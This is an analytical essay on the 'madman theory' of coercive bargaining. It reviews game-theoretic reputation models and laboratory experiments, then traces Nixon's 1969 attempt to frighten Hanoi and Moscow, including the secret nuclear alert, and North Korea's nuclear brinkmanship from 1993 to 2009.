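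Equal reputations leave both sides worse off. Each ordinary player expects only 40% of the value, because he or she can do no better than concede at once, which brings 40%. They could have had 50% each by splitting the value equally on the first day, but delay destroys at least a fifth of it. In this example, deals take nearly two and a half years to reach on average, and there is a 1% chance that both players are obstinate and never agree.

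Two ordinary players won't propose an equal split, because an obstinate player never would, and the proposal would reveal that whoever made it is ordinary. Drawing on earlier work by Roger Myerson, Abreu and Gul prove that when one player is known to be ordinary and the other might still be obstinate, the first does best to give in almost immediately, even if the chance of obstinacy is very small, provided that offers can follow one another quickly. In theory, a leader who is the only one in a dispute with any reputation for irrationality therefore has a large advantage, but the opponent can reduce it by acquiring a similar reputation.

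### Patience and modest demands

A player is stronger in this race with a greater initial chance of being obstinate, more patience than the opponent, or a smaller demand. A smaller demand helps because it leaves the opponent a larger share, so the opponent loses more by waiting for the player to give way. The opponent will keep waiting only if ordinary players who make that demand give way faster, and the faster they drop out, the sooner those who remain look obstinate.

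Suppose A demands 55% and B demands 60%, and each has a 10% chance of being obstinate. B concedes at once 23% of the time, and A never does. If each instead has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, B concedes at once 78% of the time. As obstinacy gets rarer still, the player who demands more becomes almost certain to concede at once, even if the demands differ only slightly.

This gives ordinary players a reason to imitate moderate obstinate types and avoid the greediest ones. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate types with many different demands exist, and the chance of meeting one shrinks towards zero at the same pace on both sides, delay disappears and player i's share approaches

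r_j / (r_i + r_j)

Here r_i is the player's own discount rate and r_j is the opponent's. Equally patient players split the value equally. If A discounts the future at 5% a year and B at 10%, A gets two-thirds. At this limit, a player who pretends to be mad gets no more than their patience would have secured anyway.

After the opening demands, the model's results don't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both players can make them often. This is another attraction, because few international crises have fixed rules about whose turn it is to speak. But the model requires both sides to know the initial chance that each is obstinate, and to know that the other knows it. In a real dispute, each side might think it was the more feared. Neither would then surrender on the first day, because each would be waiting for the other to do so.

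The result also depends on the obstinate types being completely inflexible. Abreu and Gul credit a referee with an example of how it can otherwise fail. Suppose an obstinate player demands 60% but would accept 48%, while an ordinary player imitating him could get 50% by dropping the act. If the opponent offers 48%, the truly obstinate player accepts, but the pretender refuses in order to get 50% and so gives himself away. An opponent who knows the madman's real breaking point can therefore test for imitators without waiting for years.

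### Obstinate computers in the laboratory

In a laboratory, unlike in real disputes, everyone can know that some bargainers are obstinate types. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) reports a series of experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model. The experimenters added computer players that stuck to a fixed demand, so a participant facing an unyielding opponent had good reason to wonder whether it was a computer that would never move or a person who might.

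People tended to copy the demands of the obstinate machines, as the theory predicts, because a player who asks for any other amount reveals that he or she is human and can give way. Embrey and colleagues also found "complementary types", who in effect gave in before the contest began by asking only for what an obstinate opponent would leave them. If the machines insisted on 60%, such a person would open by asking for 40%.

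The experiments matched the theory less well on how much people fought. Participants made aggressive demands more often than it predicts and took longer to agree. The theory already predicts that much of the value will be lost when both sides imitate obstinacy, and the longer conflicts suggest that the actual loss is larger. Participants may have misjudged how soon the other side would give way, or disliked losing to someone they suspected of pretending.

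Embrey and colleagues conclude that the model is particularly useful where the process behind obstinate play is well established. It was well established in their laboratory because they had built the obstinate players themselves. A government that faces an apparently mad leader cannot be sure that truly mad leaders exist, or that they would all make the same demand. The experiments provide good evidence that people will imitate a known obstinate type, but less evidence about whether people can persuade others that such a type exists.

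### Pretended craziness and war

In Abreu and Gul's model, the worst outcome is that nobody ever agrees. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) examines what happens when the stubborn party can start a war. It begins with a simple case much like the bluffing example above. Country A can attack or keep the peace. If it attacks, Country B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A can accept an armistice or launch total war. A strategic leader of A, who weighs the consequences, would always take the armistice, while a crazy one always attacks and always chooses total war.

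B gets 3 from peace, 1 from surrendering, 0 from total war and w from an armistice, where w is between 1 and 3. If B were certain that A was strategic, it would retaliate against any attack, since an armistice is better than surrender, so A would never attack. But suppose there is a 1% chance that A is crazy and that w is 1.1, which makes A the stronger country. After an attack, B surrenders if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that A is crazy, because an armistice is only slightly better than surrender and total war is much worse.

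A strategic leader of A can exploit this by attacking about 10% of the time. Attacks then come from crazy leaders just often enough to leave B undecided about whether to retaliate. B retaliates with probability 1/w, or 91%, so a 1% chance of craziness produces about a 10% chance of war. In roughly nine out of ten of those wars, neither leader is crazy.

The strategic leader gains nothing on average by pretending, because in equilibrium he attacks at a rate that leaves him indifferent between attacking and staying at peace. The men who bluffed the shopkeeper also gained nothing on average. In the earlier reputation models, by contrast, a player who works to build a reputation usually ends up better off.

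In the full model, either country may have a crazy leader, and B can answer an attack with an offer. If A's leader is crazy, A accepts only a generous offer, while a crazy leader in B makes a miserly offer and chooses total war if A refuses. The result depends on what each country initially believes about the other.

| Initial beliefs | What a strategic A does | How pretending affects A |
|---|---|---|
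| B is fairly likely to be crazy | Never attacks | A does not try it |
| A is fairly likely to be crazy, B probably is not | Always attacks | A gains |
| A is probably strategic, B somewhat less surely so | Sometimes attacks | A breaks even |
| B is almost surely strategic, A somewhat less surely so | Always attacks | A gains |
| Both are almost surely strategic | Sometimes attacks | A breaks even |

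Acharya and Grillo explain the pattern with two motives. The reputation motive restrains A when others think it is almost certainly sane. If A attacks too often, B stops seeing attacks as a sign of craziness and stops conceding. The defence motive makes B reluctant to concede too readily, because that would encourage A to pretend more often. A benefits from pretending when it already looks crazy enough not to have to limit its attacks, and B looks sane enough to back down. The madman strategy therefore helps least when nobody doubts a leader's sanity, though such a leader is presumably the most likely to need it.

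Whatever the beliefs, B's expected payoff is lower than it would be at peace, because it risks attack from a crazy A and usually from a strategic one as well.

Crazy leaders in this model can be satisfied. Acharya and Grillo assume that the crazy A wants more than peace would give it, but not so much that B would prefer an armistice. If the crazy A demanded more than that, B would never make the offer, and a strategic A would have no reason to imitate the crazy one. This fits McManus's view that madness without limits is a poor basis for demands. But McManus also objects that such models may not apply widely, because they define madness narrowly and make particular assumptions about how coercive bargaining works. The objection is fair, because Acharya and Grillo's crazy leader always takes the more aggressive option. This makes the leader highly predictable, so the result may not carry over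 to one who seems liable to do anything.

### Being tough instead of pretending

Leaders in these models can be sane and pretend otherwise. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, Little and Zeitzoff (2017) instead model people who really do have unusual preferences about conflict. These preferences can differ from their material interests, and people who end up with more resources reproduce more. Some people are "irrationally" tough and will reject a poor offer even when fighting would leave them worse off. Their toughness wins them better bargains but also leads to more wasteful conflicts. Little and Zeitzoff find that evolution produces such biases, which inevitably lead to some conflict.

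The tough person in this model is bound by his own preferences, like the driver without a steering wheel, so he has to fight when the offer is too low. An imitator wants the tough person's better bargains without having to fight.

However, toughness is of little use if nobody notices it. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* argues that a bias towards toughness can survive evolution when opponents observe how tough a bargainer is and adjust their behaviour to it. If a shopkeeper can't tell a man who would really burn down the shop from 180 bluffers, that man gets his money only one time in three and otherwise has to carry out his threat.

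## Nixon's attempt to frighten Hanoi and Moscow in 1969

Richard Nixon had promised voters an end to the Vietnam War. He spent much of 1969, his first year as president, trying to frighten North Vietnam and its Soviet ally into a settlement on terms favorable to him. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, sent private warnings, set a deadline, and put American nuclear forces on alert shortly before it expired. The American and Soviet governments have since released many of their papers, so historians can compare what Nixon wanted the Soviets to think with what the Soviet ambassador told Moscow about him.

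### Why Nixon looked to Moscow

Nixon did not expect to win the war outright. According to a collection of declassified documents, Burr and Kimball (2015), *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*, he wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam together, which would give the government in Saigon a decent chance of surviving for another two to five years. Hanoi refused, but Nixon thought Moscow could persuade it to agree. According to an earlier collection, Burr and Kimball (2002), *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, he told French president Charles de Gaulle in February 1969 that the Soviets supplied 85% of North Vietnam's weapons and had great influence there.

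In March Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum on how to use that influence. He advised making the Soviets worry that Washington was losing patience and "may get out of control".

Nixon was asking a lot of the Soviets. They would have to press Hanoi, their ally, to prevent damage that would fall mostly on North Vietnam. For the Soviets, the damage threatened, D, was small unless the war spread. The loss from conceding, c, included the risk of driving Hanoi towards China, Moscow's rival.

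Nixon's confidence in threats went back to the Korean War. Eisenhower believed that a nuclear warning to China, passed through India, had helped end that war in 1953. When he repeated the story to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965, Benjamin Read, a State Department official, searched for the warning but found no record of anything so specific. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had told the Indian prime minister only that the United States would probably fight harder and that the conflict might spread. In explaining the war's end, Burr and Kimball (2022), in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, give more weight to Stalin's death, the eventual flexibility of the Communist negotiators and the conventional bombing of North Korea. Nixon's confidence may therefore have rested on a mistaken account of how the war ended.

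### The warnings

Nixon's first attempt was a feint in April 1969, when he ordered the Navy to practise laying mines, hoping that Hanoi would expect it to close the port of Haiphong. Aircraft from the carrier *Enterprise* made practice runs in Subic Bay in the Philippines in May. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, had "serious reservations", and the North Vietnamese did not change their position. But the exercises alarmed two investigators for a Senate subcommittee, who learned in August that the Navy had shipped 1,000 mines to Subic Bay and suspected that Nixon was about to widen the war.

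Nixon also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 14 May. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) summarises Dobrynin's record of the meeting. Nixon said that the North Vietnamese refused to negotiate seriously because they expected American public opinion to make him give in. He said that if they did not change course, he could persuade the public that "other measures" were necessary. But earlier that day Kissinger had told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam, provided that a reasonable interval passed first. That concession did not make Nixon sound ready to risk a nuclear war over the outcome.

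In July 1969, Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a Frenchman with contacts in Hanoi, to deliver an unwritten warning. If the Paris peace talks had produced no solution by 1 November, the anniversary of Johnson's halt to the bombing of the North, Nixon would regretfully have to take "measures of great consequence and force". Although the threat was severe, Nixon presented himself as sane and reluctant to carry it out.

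Other warnings were cruder. On 22 July President Nguyen Van Thieu of South Vietnam told political allies that Nixon was getting advice to use a nuclear weapon against the North. Kimball and Burr (2018) ask when Thieu learned this and from whom. On 3 August Nixon told the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceausescu, who had his own channels to Hanoi, that he did not make idle threats.

On 27 September Nixon telephoned Kissinger, by prior arrangement, while Kissinger was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks. This came close to claiming that events were beyond his control, but the claim was weak because Nixon was the person best placed to stop the train.

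Nixon also had a more direct approach in mind. *The Madman Myth* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) quotes an instruction he gave Kissinger around the time of the October alert. Kissinger was to shake his head and tell Dobrynin that he was sorry, but Nixon was "out of control". The instruction doesn't prove that Kissinger ever delivered the line.

In *Madmen and Realists*, a review of a recent book by James Boys, Freedman (2026) finds Boys convincing on Eisenhower's influence. Eisenhower had played the reasonable man while Dulles sounded dangerous. Nixon and Kissinger reversed this division of labour, with Nixon as the dangerous one. White House tapes recorded them discussing how Kissinger could tell other governments that he could not control his boss. Nixon did not install the taping system until 1971, so the recordings show that the two men kept the idea in mind, but they are not direct evidence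 of what Kissinger said in 1969.

### Duck Hook

Nixon did have plans for an attack. On 20 July the Navy finished a plan, called Duck Hook, to mine Haiphong with aircraft from one, two or three carriers. By October Kissinger's staff had added the bombing of cities and industry.

A planning paper of 13 September went further and included nuclear options. One was a "clean" attack, probably meaning one with little fallout, on three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos. Another was an attack on two railway lines to China. Burr and Kimball think this may be the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. They also conclude that Nixon regarded nuclear weapons as militarily unusable in Vietnam, so on nuclear war he was probably an unbound speaker, who would have backed down.

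The conventional part of the threat was more serious, but it faced opposition at home. Opponents of the war had called a national protest, the Moratorium, for 15 October and more demonstrations for mid-November. Nixon worried that an attack in early November would provoke a "massive adverse reaction" just before the November demonstrations. In late September he asked Kissinger whether they could attack before 15 October instead. Kissinger said they could, but that it would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them". They had given Hanoi until 1 November, and attacking early would have suggested that meeting Nixon's deadlines would not prevent an attack.

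On 8 October, Laird sent Nixon a severe critique of a related plan by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. He warned that the United States might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days and kill many civilians. The CIA thought North Vietnam could get by on reserves and overland imports. Nixon called off the operation that month. The publisher's summary of Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Specter* (2015) attributes the decision to Hanoi's defiance, the protests, dissent within the administration and fear of the public reaction.

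Nixon now had a deadline three weeks away and no attack to go with it.

### The secret alert

The alert replaced the attack. On 9 October General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned that Kissinger wanted a plan to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was preparing for any eventuality "on or about 1 November". In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, to stop all training flights from 8 a.m. on 13 October. They specified that the measures "should be discernible to the Soviets but should not be threatening".

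| October 1969 | What American forces did |
|---|---|
| 13 | Bombers stopped training flights, and more of them went on ground alert |
| 16 | A naval task force began operating in the Sea of Japan |
| 18 | Bombers resumed flying |
| 20 | The destroyer *Orleck* intercepted and shadowed the *Svirsk*, a Soviet merchant ship |
| 25 | Bombers stopped training flights again |
| 27–30 | Nuclear-armed B-52s flew the operation called Giant Lance |
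| 30 | Forces returned to normal |

Ships also gathered in the Gulf of Aden, and the Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. Commanders left the formal alert level, known as DEFCON, unchanged.

Accounts of Giant Lance differ on where the bombers went. In *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam*, the historian Jeremi Suri describes 18 B-52s racing towards the Soviet Union on 18-hour flights. Sechser and Fuhrmann write that the bombers turned back just short of Soviet airspace. But Strategic Air Command's order of 23 October, which Burr and Kimball published, assigned them to an orbit over eastern Alaska. The order is the better guide to what the bombers were supposed to do, and a Soviet radar operator would have had less reason to mistake aircraft circling over Alaska for the start of an attack.

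Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice the alert, but not the American public or the allies. Press officers could say only that they did not comment on readiness tests. Backing down from a public ultimatum would have embarrassed him. Secrecy avoided that risk, but it also meant that the alert did little to commit him to following through.

### What Moscow and Hanoi noticed

Kissinger at first took Dobrynin's request to see Nixon as a sign of a possible "big break" on Vietnam. On 20 October, the day of the meeting, he put the chance of success at 30% in one telephone call and, less than an hour and a half later, at 10% in another. State Department historians record both estimates in a footnote to Wheeler (1969), *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*.

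Dobrynin had come to complain rather than to offer help, and he read out a statement saying that American positions on Europe, the Middle East, China and Vietnam contradicted Nixon's talk of better relations. Nixon answered that the Soviets would not "break him" and that, without their help, the United States would use its own methods in Vietnam. By Dobrynin's account, Nixon seemed nervous at first but then replied calmly and clearly. Dobrynin concluded that Nixon was starting to worry that the war would ruin his presidency as it had ruined Johnson's.

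American intelligence agencies were meanwhile looking for signs of alarm. The CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), dated 27 October, identified only one military action that seemed clearly related to the alert, and even that might have been a response to something else. The CIA thought two Soviet warships had turned round in the Red Sea because of nearby American ships and a coup in Somalia. It found no "acute concern", and no trace of the alert in Soviet or Chinese news or diplomacy. A day later, *Summary of Soviet Reactions to US Operations* (1969), from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, reported "normal activity" in the Soviet rocket forces, air defences and ground forces.

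Soviet ships shadowed some American ones, so the Soviet navy had noticed part of the operation, but it is unknown whether anyone in the Kremlin connected these movements with Vietnam. Soviet officials never mentioned the alert to the Nixon administration, and Burr and Kimball found no sign of it in the memoirs of Dobrynin or of Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister. In their 2003 article *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, they write that the Soviets "may not even have noticed".

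Hanoi's negotiating position did not change either. The alert ended two days before the 1 November deadline, which passed without an attack. On 3 November, Nixon asked Americans for patience in a televised speech. He then adopted a slower policy of withdrawing American troops while trying to strengthen South Vietnam's army. Anyone in Hanoi who had thought the warning was a bluff now had good evidence for that view.

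### Why it failed

An obvious explanation is that the signal was too obscure. Nixon asked for measures that the Soviets would notice but not find threatening, and such measures were unlikely to frighten them. Soviet analysts were also unlikely to work out the operation's purpose when Nixon's own generals did not know it. Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained to Laird on 6 November that he could not easily measure its success because "the objectives of the test are unknown".

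The purpose of the 1969 nuclear alert is still in some dispute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. They considered whether Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. The two countries were in a border conflict, and American intelligence had reported Soviet interest in attacking Chinese nuclear sites.

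Vietnam is the more likely motive. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had described worldwide signals to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnam. The planning papers mentioned the Vietnam deadline. More than 35 years later, Kissinger told Suri that the signals were meant to back up American threats and push the Soviets for help in Vietnam. Nixon may also have had China in mind, but that would have made the signal even harder to interpret.

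Sagan and Suri (2003) report in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that officials and commanders fought some of the orders, ignored or only partly obeyed others, and carried out a few more vigorously than the White House had intended when this suited their own organisations. The abstract calls the operation "loosely coupled" to the president's orders. So even an attentive Soviet observer would have seen actions that reflected both Nixon's intentions and the habits of the American armed forces.

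Sechser and Fuhrmann are more sceptical of the approach. They argue that leaders usually overestimate their control over events, and so don't feel the fear of accidental war that brinkmanship depends on. In 19 crises involving nuclear threats, they found that leaders rarely voiced this fear. In more than 200 attempts at military coercion, states with nuclear weapons succeeded slightly less often than states without them. They write that the 1969 alert at best confused the Soviets and at worst struck them as a bluff. This is more than the evidence supports, because the Soviet leaders may not have known that there was anything to interpret. For the same reason, the episode is also weak evidence of how they would have responded to a danger they could plainly see.

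Freedman's simpler explanation is that nobody really believed Nixon was mad. Dobrynin didn't in June. In *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin*, Kissinger (1969) told Nixon that the ambassador had praised the administration's "deliberateness and precision" and had said that Moscow preferred careful planners because they were more predictable. This may have been flattery, but Dobrynin said he had reported the same thing to his government. According to the description of Boys's book, *US grand strategy and the Madman Theory*, Nixon's version of the tactic was tightly controlled and behind the scenes. Seeming so controlled would have made it harder for him to persuade people that he had lost control.

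But Dobrynin later changed his view. Sechser and Fuhrmann quote a cable in which he told Moscow of Nixon's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam. Dobrynin's reports could reach the Soviet leadership, since Gromyko had sent the Politburo, the ruling committee, his *Memorandum of conversation of the Ambassador of the USSR to the USA* (1969), a record of a July talk with Kissinger. Nixon's performance therefore had some success with the person who saw it most often, but it did not bring him Soviet help.

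So disbelief in Nixon's madness cannot fully explain why his threats failed. Dobrynin seems to have linked Nixon's agitation to his troubles at home, and an emotional president who fears his voters may look more likely to withdraw than to escalate. Burr and Kimball also argue that Nixon and Kissinger greatly overestimated Moscow's power over Hanoi. If they are right, even a terrified Soviet government might not have been able to give Nixon what he wanted. They add that the superpowers were not in a crisis in October 1969, which could have made a nuclear alert seem pointless.

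Domestic opposition helps to explain why Nixon did not carry out his threat, but Hanoi had defied him before he dropped Duck Hook. Any of these problems might have defeated the strategy on its own, and a single case cannot show which mattered most. Hanoi's determination and the limits of Soviet influence are the most important for judging the madman theory, though, because Nixon could not have removed them by playing the madman better.

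### The danger of accidents

The alert created risks even though it produced little fear. The United States had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock from 1961 until 1968. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), it stopped after a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs exploded and scattered plutonium over a large area. Giant Lance put nuclear weapons back in the air the following year. The B-52s also had to refuel in flight, flying very close to tankers full of fuel.

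A Soviet misunderstanding of the alert could have been more dangerous than a crash. The Pentagon had already scheduled High Heels, a worldwide exercise in which commanders practised the procedures for nuclear war. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons while they watched real American forces go on alert and stop transmitting. The exercise's extra message traffic could also delay urgent reports of Soviet reactions. Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited High Heels to officials in the Washington area. Planners had also decided against extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because of the risk of an incident.

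These precautions reduced the danger but didn't remove it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 20 October, a week into the alert, Laird's staff were still preparing questions for him about whether the risks were manageable. Sagan and Suri call the result "the worst of all worlds", because the alert was both ineffective and dangerous. Kissinger told Suri that the operation was a warning designed to be safe, and denied that a madman theory had ever been in operation. Even if the chance of disaster was small, Nixon gained little from it, because the Soviets would have discovered most of these risks only after something had gone wrong.

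### Did the strategy work later?

Nixon kept trying to seem dangerous after 1969. During a crisis in Jordan in September 1970, he told reporters, supposedly off the record, that it was not a bad thing if Moscow thought him capable of "irrational or unpredictable action". In August 1972 Kissinger told a Pentagon official that the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that opponents would think the Americans might be crazy and might go much further.

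The best evidence that the strategy later worked comes from 1972. North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the spring, and in May Nixon mined Haiphong and bombed the North heavily, as he had planned to do in 1969. Dobrynin had predicted that Nixon would hold back to protect his coming summit in Moscow, but Nixon went ahead and the Soviets still received him. In October Hanoi stopped insisting that Thieu leave office before a ceasefire. When the talks broke down, American bombers struck Hanoi and Haiphong for 11 days in December, and the parties signed the Paris peace accords in January 1973. A defender of the strategy could say that Nixon had finally shown he would do what careful observers thought he would not, and that this made Hanoi afraid of what he would do next.

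This argument has some force, since Nixon's conduct in 1972 must have made his threats more credible than they had been in 1969. But he achieved this by carrying them out, and a sane president with strong reasons to fight could have done the same. Dobrynin misjudged Nixon's priorities by overestimating how much the summit mattered to Nixon. The bombing and mining also directly damaged North Vietnam, whatever its leaders thought of Nixon's state of mind.

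Nixon was also asking for less. In January 1971 Kissinger told Dobrynin that the United States would no longer insist on the withdrawal of North Vietnamese troops from the South, which had been its central demand in 1969. This greatly lowered Hanoi's critical risk, so a threat could now succeed even if it was weaker than the one that had failed.

The timing also makes the December bombing unlikely to have been the main cause. Kissinger and the North Vietnamese negotiator Le Duc Tho had reached a deal in October, and it was Thieu who rejected it. The final terms differed little from that draft. The bombing may have helped bring Hanoi back to negotiations and reassure Saigon, but it cannot explain concessions Hanoi had made two months earlier.

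Another alert came in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire, and Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level to DEFCON 3 while Nixon was drunk. No Soviet troops came, but Burr and Kimball regard Brezhnev's message as a bluff. If it was, he would not have sent troops even without the alert.

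Kimball concludes in his History News Network article that the madman theory has worked for some leaders but did not work for Nixon and Kissinger in Vietnam. Overturning that conclusion would require evidence from Hanoi that its leaders made concessions because they feared Nixon was irrational, and not just because he was bombing them and had improved his offer. Their concessions mostly amounted to a delay. In August 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two". North Vietnam took Saigon in April 1975, a little over two years after the accords.

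## North Korea and the use of real risk

Nixon's nuclear alert created real dangers, but the Soviets could not see most of them, so those dangers gave them no reason to concede. North Korea's leaders, by contrast, have repeatedly taken dangerous steps in plain view since 1993, and some of those steps have brought them fuel, money or a meeting with an American president. The danger itself may have done more to win these concessions than any reputation for madness, though outsiders often call the behaviour mad.

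### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "the threat that leaves something to chance". Someone who makes such a threat does something that might cause a disaster by accident, and continues until the other side gives way. A threat to cause the disaster on purpose would be hard to believe.

Suppose the man in the shop demands $30,000, pours petrol over the floor, and stands in it striking matches. The first match has a 1% chance of starting a fire, and the chance rises by one percentage point with each later match because the fumes are building up. A fire would destroy the $1 million shop and badly burn the man.

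The shopkeeper's critical risk is 3%, so she would not accept a match riskier than that even if she knew it would be his last. For the man, giving up would cost $30,000 compared with leaving with the money. If a fire would cost him the equivalent of $600,000, he will stop when the risk from the next match passes 5%.

| Match | Chance that this match starts a fire | Chance of a fire by this point |
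|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 4% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 5% | 14.2% |

The shopkeeper tolerates less risk, so she gives way first, before the fourth match at the latest. By then they may have run a 5.9% risk of fire, which is more than either would have accepted in a single gamble. If they had known each other's limits, she would have paid before the first match, because she would have known he would outlast her.

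The man does not have to seem mad. Anyone can falsely claim that he can't stop himself, but a bluffer who lights matches while standing in petrol puts himself in real danger. Ellsberg's victim could expect the blackmailer not to carry out his threat, because punishing was a choice, whereas chance decides whether a lit match starts a fire. The man also has an obvious reason to stop once she pays, so she can be fairly confident that he will. Seeming mad could still help him by making her think he would accept a 20% risk instead of 5%.

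Using real risk to coerce an opponent works only if disaster can happen by accident. A roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, points out that Schelling's idea assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) put numbers into a model of the Cuban missile crisis and concluded that the crisis came very close to the brink, though their estimate depends on the model.

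### The crisis of 1993–94

When the Cold War ended, North Korea's allies in Moscow and Beijing opened relations with South Korea and stopped subsidising trade with the North. The North's economy collapsed, and famine followed. The nuclear programme then became a major source of leverage as well as a possible deterrent, according to *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy* (Wertz, 2018). The country had a small reactor at Yongbyon whose spent fuel could yield plutonium for bombs, and it was building two larger reactors.

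The United States made its first concessions before the crisis. In 1991 it announced that it would withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two allies cancelled Team Spirit, a large annual military exercise. These steps met North Korea's stated conditions for admitting inspectors, but they also suited the United States, which was reducing its nuclear deployments around the world.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found signs that North Korea might have secretly made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. When they asked for a special inspection in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It suspended the withdrawal after talks in which the United States promised not to use or threaten force. Then it removed the spent fuel from its reactor, which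 it would need to do to extract more plutonium.

North Korea's demands in these years included security assurances, normal relations with Washington and help with energy. It took a real risk by moving visibly towards a bomb while the United States was saying that it would not allow one. Bill Clinton's administration also added to the risk by considering sanctions and, as iNFOnews reported, a cruise missile strike on the nuclear complex. William Perry, who had been secretary of defence at the time, said in 2017 that Washington had often repeated its vow to stop a North Korean bomb, "but then we really meant it".

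War could have begun without either government choosing it. The National Security Archive (2013) describes records in which North Korean officers warned that they would not let the United States gather troops nearby, as it had before the Iraq war, and might strike first. A sane government could make this threat sincerely, because waiting may be worse than attacking if a much stronger enemy is assembling an invasion force. But Perry believed that North Korea's unpredictability obliged the allies to prepare militarily before imposing sanctions, and those preparations could have looked like the start of an invasion. He later told North Korean officials that his greatest fear had been a war through miscalculation (National Security Archive, 2014). North Korea's apparent unpredictability therefore made a concession more attractive but also made war more likely.

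*U.S. Believed It Would Have Won A War With North Korea* (2017) reports that the Pentagon expected to win, but estimated that 490,000 South Korean and 52,000 American military personnel would be killed or wounded in the first three months. South Korea's defence minister told Perry in April 1994 that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out". Much of this threat came from ordinary artillery. The Belfer Center's *Understanding the North Korea Threat* notes that thousands of guns in tunnels near the border could devastate Seoul, and that Washington discovered this in 1994, long before North Korea had a usable nuclear arsenal.

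A rough calculation shows that such a threat needs little credibility to work. At only $1 million per military casualty, and without counting civilians or buildings, the war would cost $542 billion. American officials later expected South Korea to spend about $3 billion on the settlement. That would be worth paying even if it cut the risk of war by only slightly more than half a percentage point.

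Former President Jimmy Carter flew to North Korea in June 1994 as a private citizen and worked out the terms of a deal with its leader, Kim Il Sung. Kim died in July, but the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and its plutonium plant, and eventually to dismantle them. According to KEDO, the consortium Washington set up to carry out the deal, the United States promised in return 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs.

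Clinton also promised personally, in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the fuel. But he could not make Congress pay, and Congress was reluctant to fund the oil. Deliveries ran late, and work on the reactors was slow.

The freeze on plutonium lasted about eight years and was a substantial concession, since the CIA estimated that the two unfinished reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But North Korea never fully accepted the inspectors' safeguards, and by 1998 American intelligence had seen signs that it was seeking technology to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. In October 2002 George W. Bush's administration confronted North Korea about enrichment and then stopped the oil shipments. North Korea left the treaty and resumed extracting plutonium.

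Volpe (2017), in *The Unraveling of North Korea's Proliferation Blackmail Strategy*, analyses how North Korea used its nuclear latency, meaning its capacity to build a bomb, to compel concessions. Latency has an advantage over a pure threat of violence because the threatener can offer to limit it in return. Inspectors can verify a limit such as a reactor shutdown, but not a volatile leader's future restraint.

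### What the nuclear tests brought

The next bargain was more ambitious on paper. In September 2005, at talks that also included South Korea, China, Japan and Russia, North Korea promised to give up all its nuclear weapons and programmes in exchange for energy and economic help. *Marching Toward a U.S.-North Korea Summit* (2018) contrasts this with 1994, when the North promised only a freeze.

The bargain stalled almost immediately. The US Treasury had just named a bank in Macau as a money-laundering concern, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean assets there. North Korea wanted the money back and was still demanding light-water reactors. It launched a long-range missile in July 2006 and conducted its first nuclear test a few months later.

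The United Nations imposed sanctions, but the Bush administration also tried harder to negotiate because it wanted to halt plutonium production. Under a February 2007 agreement, North Korea shut down Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, and the United States helped it recover the $25 million. In October 2008 Washington took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. This is the best example of a nuclear test apparently winning concessions, since North Korea had demanded the money before the test and got it afterwards. But the test mattered because it proved that the country could explode a nuclear device, so it would have been just as worrying if a cautious and polite government had carried it out.

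These concessions delayed further launches and tests for about two years. North Korea blew up a cooling tower at Yongbyon but would not disclose its uranium programme or agree to written terms for verification. In 2009 it launched another long-range rocket, expelled the monitors and tested a second bomb.

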